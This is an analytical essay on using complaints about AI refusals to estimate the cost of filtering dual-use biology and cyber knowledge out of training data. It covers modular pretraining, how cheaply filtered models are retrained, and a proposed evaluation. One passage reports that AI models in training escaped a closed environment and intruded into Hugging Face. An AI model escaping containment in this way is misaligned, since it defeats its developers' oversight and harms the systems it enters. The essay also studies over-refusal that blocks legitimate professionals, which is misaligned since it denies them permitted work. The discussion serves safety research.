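A large number of complaints doesn't make up for each one being weak evidence. If 100 complaints were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.06, they would raise the probability that removal has a high cost from 50% to 99.7%. But complaints from 100 people blocked by the same classifier aren't independent. Once we know the classifier is broad, we expect more complaints whether the cost of removal is high or low, so each new one adds little evidence.

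Someone who works on data filtering can also complain about refusals. Kyle O'Brien (2026), joint first author of *Deep Ignorance*, has run into Fable's limits on AI research in his pretraining experiments. The model orchestrated and monitored his training runs without trouble, but its safeguards flagged ambitious infrastructure work, especially analyzing records of how graphics processors spend their time. He wrote that he didn't yet have "a great sense of the impact" of being moved to Opus. His complaint is credible and specific, but it doesn't include an estimate of the loss.

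### Complaints as a record of demand

The best argument for using complaints is that they show which dual-use questions professionals ask. Developers need to know this when they plan a filter, and benchmark writers often have to guess. The virologist in Taiwan asked about enteroviruses, Hugging Face needed help reading an attacker's commands, and the Nigerian researcher needed viral sequences for a vaccine. A filter could put each of these legitimate uses at risk, and a developer might not have thought of any of them.

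Complaints that quote the blocked question are the most useful for estimating removal costs, because a developer can check whether the filter would remove the documents that answer the question. A complaint like "Fable won't answer biology questions" is too vague to check this way.

Demand is only one part of the cost, though:

expected loss = questions asked × drop in the share answered correctly × harm per lost answer

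Suppose professionals ask 1,000 questions a month about laboratory chemicals like saponin, and filtering lowers the share of correct answers by one percentage point. They lose 10 correct answers a month. If they also ask 50 questions a month about how enteroviruses behave inside cells, and filtering lowers the share of correct answers to those by 60 points, they lose another 30. The chemical questions could easily produce more complaints about refusals and still matter less to a decision about filtering.

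Removing dual-use knowledge may only slightly worsen a model's answer, even to a question that a classifier always blocks. A filter aimed at weapons would presumably leave the documentation for git and most of the biochemistry of plant compounds in the training data. Knowledge close to the removed topic can survive too, as the models that Rathi and Radford trained without medicine showed no noticeable decline on multiple-choice biology questions. A professional who already has the relevant paper or log can also paste it into the prompt.

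AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data when it developed Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. The company removed the data from both the training text and the environments where the model practises tasks by trial and error, while trying to keep general coding skills. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

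If the score is the share of tasks completed, failures doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Some of that loss would fall on defenders, because finding flaws in their own code takes much the same skill as an attack. But the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor, so a user who upgraded might notice only an improvement. The test also leaves out much of what security teams complained about, such as reading logs and analysing malware. Researchers could use complaints to identify those tasks and Moonshot's method to measure the loss on them, but nobody seems to have done so.

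### Whether the knowledge can be restored

Removal could harm some professionals more than refusals do. Verified access can get a virologist past a classifier, but it can't unlock knowledge that the model never learned. *Position* (2026), which argues that alignment methods could also serve censors, notes that a model can't produce information that was absent from pretraining unless someone teaches it later or supplies it as context. Today's complaints come mostly from people without verified access, but removal would also take the knowledge away from people who have it.

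How serious this is depends on how easily someone can teach the model the missing knowledge later. Maiwald and colleagues restored their filtered protein models for at most $79. They estimated that one full retraining run for a filtered language model like EleutherAI's would take about 10 hours on an H200, a high-end graphics processor, and cost $50. That assumes someone already has suitable documents and knows how to do the training. Retraining may also restore only some of the knowledge, since O'Brien reports that the retrained models still performed well below the unfiltered one.

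A developer can also plan from the start to restore removed knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method called GRAM, which stores knowledge of each dual-use subject in its own removable module. Every layer of the model has a large core network and several small modules. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module are both active. Training on such papers always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half in the main experiment), so most virology-specific knowledge collects in the module. The provider can later switch the module off for the public and on for a virologist.

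The team trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. With a subject's module switched off, the model predicted text on that subject about as badly as a model trained with that subject filtered out. With the module on, it did about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Four modules allow 16 combinations from a single training run, whereas filtering requires a new run for each combination.

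GRAM also worked better with unlabelled documents. The team measured how much of an ordinary model's training was needed to match each method's performance on the removed subjects. When only half the training data had labels, the figure was 60% for GRAM and 85% for filtering, so filtering had removed less. The filtered model had learned from the unlabelled virology papers as it would from ordinary text, while in GRAM much of that learning still seems to have gone into the virology module.

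If this works in commercial models, verified professionals need not lose much from removal. But Roland and colleagues tested nothing larger than 5 billion parameters, and they don't know how later chat training would affect the separation. They also measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models answer questions correctly. Some knowledge may not separate at all. If a vaccine and a weapon depend on the same facts, those facts will be in the same module, and an unverified vaccine researcher will lose them.

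If a virologist can repair an open-weight model for $50, or fill the gap by uploading a paper, an attacker can too. So the easier it is to restore the knowledge in such a model, the less its removal hinders legitimate users, but the less it protects against misuse. A closed provider can avoid this by controlling the knowledge modules itself.

### Three positions on restricting knowledge

Researchers who argue publicly about restriction mostly don't rely on complaints. Joshua Saxe was the technical lead for AI security at Meta and, according to ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, recently left to co-found Abundant Security. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders should have wide access to the strongest models because they far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. He also argues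 that AI adds less to what skilled attackers can do, since they can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means.

Saxe also thinks restricting closed models would do little to stop attackers, and he calls it "a losing battle." Open-weight models are only a few months behind, he argues, and anyone can strip out their safety training. Attackers also have reason to avoid closed models because the provider may be watching. He therefore wants closed models to offer full cybersecurity abilities, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, so that Western businesses don't come to depend on Chinese models that run commands on their servers.

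In a separate post, *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe says measures such as sending security questions to weaker models could hold back people who build tools for defenders. His reasoning applies at least as strongly to removal, which would take the ability away from verified defenders too. But his reasoning depends on defenders adopting AI faster than attackers, and we can't learn from complaints about refusals whether they will.

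The Hugging Face intrusion, disclosed about two weeks after Saxe's July statement, points to a risk that his argument doesn't cover. ChinaTalk reports that the intruders were OpenAI models, still in training, that had escaped from a closed environment. Monitoring customers would not have caught them, because no customer was involved. Training them without material on exploits might have made the intrusion harder, but it would also have made them less useful to the defenders Saxe has in mind.

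In biology, the main public disagreement is about whether a filter can be precise enough. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company decided against filtering as its main protection against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific information had little effect on what the models could do. Removing enough to make a real difference would probably have taken out a very broad range of biology and chemistry and made the models much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models get better at looking things up. Anthropic preferred classifiers, which it can adjust when someone finds a way around them.

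Wei's account is better evidence of a high removal cost than any complaint about a refusal, because it concerns removal and comes from a company that had tried it. It is weaker evidence than a measurement, since Wei gave no figures, and it does not fit easily with the earlier results of Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, whose filter reduced hazardous knowledge without a significant loss elsewhere. However, their filter had a modest effect, and Wei was describing the cost of removing much more.

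Wei made the case against filtering in an explanation that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, circulated. O'Brien replied by asking how much neighbouring knowledge Anthropic had lost, how carefully it had filtered, and whether it had run full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked whether the company had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In his own project, adding more general biology had made up for most of the loss.

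O'Brien suggested that a company could avoid much of the trade-off by making two models. It would train one on filtered data and give it to nearly everyone, then continue training a copy on the removed documents and offer that copy only to people who register, such as biologists. This assumes that relatively few scientists need the dual-use knowledge and that the risk of misuse comes mainly from the general public. An unaffiliated virologist might still fail to get registered, as several people on OpenAI's forum failed to get verified access.

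He treated open-weight models differently from closed ones. A closed model is protected by classifiers and monitoring, so people can reasonably disagree about whether filtering is worthwhile. An open-weight model loses that protection once someone downloads it, and anyone who removes the refusals can access whatever knowledge is in the weights.

By the fall of 2026, O'Brien had become less confident in filtering as a safeguard. He now considers it insufficient on its own for open-weight models, because attackers can retrain them or supply the missing documents, and he worries that his work on *Deep Ignorance* painted "a too rosy picture." In 2025 he thought that an attacker who already had the documents would gain little from a model. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents speed up his own work, even though he already knows how to program.

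This lowers his estimate of how much filtering achieves. It doesn't increase the harm to professionals and may reduce it, since an agent that can work from supplied documents is also useful to a virologist.

### When silence is evidence

Hardly anyone complains about filtered models, but this is strong evidence that filtering does little harm only if someone would probably have found and reported a gap.

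Suppose many professionals compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one and, as before, the chance that one of them documents a gap is 0.6 if removal is costly and 0.1 if it is not. If nobody reports a gap, the probability that removal is costly should fall from 50% to 31%. If hardly anyone makes the comparison, and both chances are ten times smaller, the absence of reports should lower it only to 49%.

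| | Many people compare | Hardly anyone compares |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a documented gap if removal is costly | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Chance of a documented gap if removal is cheap | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Belief after a documented gap | 86% | 86% |
| Belief after silence | 31% | 49% |

A documented gap is equally strong evidence in both columns, because the ratio is 6 in each, but silence is almost no evidence in the second column. Released language models are much closer to that column, since users usually can't see the error, don't have a matched model and don't know exactly what the developer removed.

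The lack of public complaints about missing biology in gpt-oss therefore shouldn't change anyone's estimate much. OpenAI tested the model and found that it did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, which is much better evidence that the removal did little harm.

Complaints may be somewhat more informative for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot disclosed the filtering and engineers can often see that code has failed. If security teams use the model for several months without complaining, that would be modest evidence that they lost little. The evidence would be stronger if they could compare it with the unfiltered version.

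### Replaying the blocked questions

Researchers could turn complaints into evidence about removal by giving the blocked questions to two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is Rathi and Radford's test on health questions, but its questions came from the public rather than from professionals whose questions had been blocked, and an AI model graded the answers.

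Researchers would first collect the exact wording of blocked questions from public posts and from professionals willing to share their records, and add ordinary questions from neighbouring subjects. For biology, they could then use EleutherAI's 6.9-billion-parameter models, which anyone can download in filtered and unfiltered versions, after giving both versions the same chat training. Each model should answer every question several times, both with and without a relevant paper attached.

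Experts would grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and mark each one as correct, wrong, an abstention (some form of "I don't know") or a refusal. Two experts should grade each answer, since one alone can miss a confidently worded error about an obscure virus.

Refusals need a separate mark because a reader who sees only the scores could mistake blocked answers for a lack of knowledge. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a benchmark in chemistry, biology and materials science, counts an answer as incorrect when a safety filter blocks it, which happened to Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on questions about viruses. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions in stories, shows how large the mistake could be. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, but the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered, several of which were among the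 hardest in the set.

The pair of marks for each question would show what the filter had done:

| Unfiltered model | Filtered model | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The filter spared this knowledge, so the complaint was about a refusal only |
| Correct | Wrong | Filtering caused a loss that the user may not notice |
| Correct | Abstaining | Filtering caused a loss, but the user knows to look elsewhere |
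| Correct | Refused | The filtered model may be refusing because it can't tell harmless questions from dangerous ones |
| Wrong or abstaining | Wrong or abstaining | The question shows nothing about filtering, because neither model could answer it |
| Refused | Any | The question shows nothing until researchers remove the refusal training |

Suppose the researchers test 200 questions and the unfiltered model answers 80 correctly. Of those 80, the filtered model gets 60 right, gets 15 wrong and abstains on five. It has lost a quarter of the correct answers, and three-quarters of those losses are silent because the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. If the filtered model also gets four questions right that the unfiltered one missed, about four of the 20 losses may also be due to chance.

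The filtered model's answers with a paper attached would show how much of the loss a professional could repair. If the model recovers 18 of the 20 answers, the main loss is the time people spend finding the right paper. If it recovers only five, the model lacks background that one document can't supply, and the loss is much greater.

Models this small would limit what the test could show. EleutherAI didn't try to make them competitive with other models of their size, and stopped when the unfiltered one reached 50% on the public version of its biology test. Many of the questions professionals ask would be too hard for both the filtered and unfiltered models, so a result based on easier questions might not cover the knowledge experts value most.

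A small loss also wouldn't show that filtering does little harm to leading models. Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size on the removed subjects, as Maiwald and colleagues found for proteins. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more about the specific subject. But a much larger filtered model might work out some missing facts from what it does know, or find them with a search tool. Testing a small model without tools can't show which effect is stronger.

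People post about refusals that annoyed them, so a test built from their complaints would measure the loss on those questions and not on the ones a virologist asks in an ordinary week. A random sample of questions from the records of a few laboratories would fix this, if the laboratories agreed to share them.

Testing larger models would solve the problem of size, but only developers have suitable pairs. Moonshot already has two versions of K3.1 Pro and could test both on the questions that security teams say other models refused.
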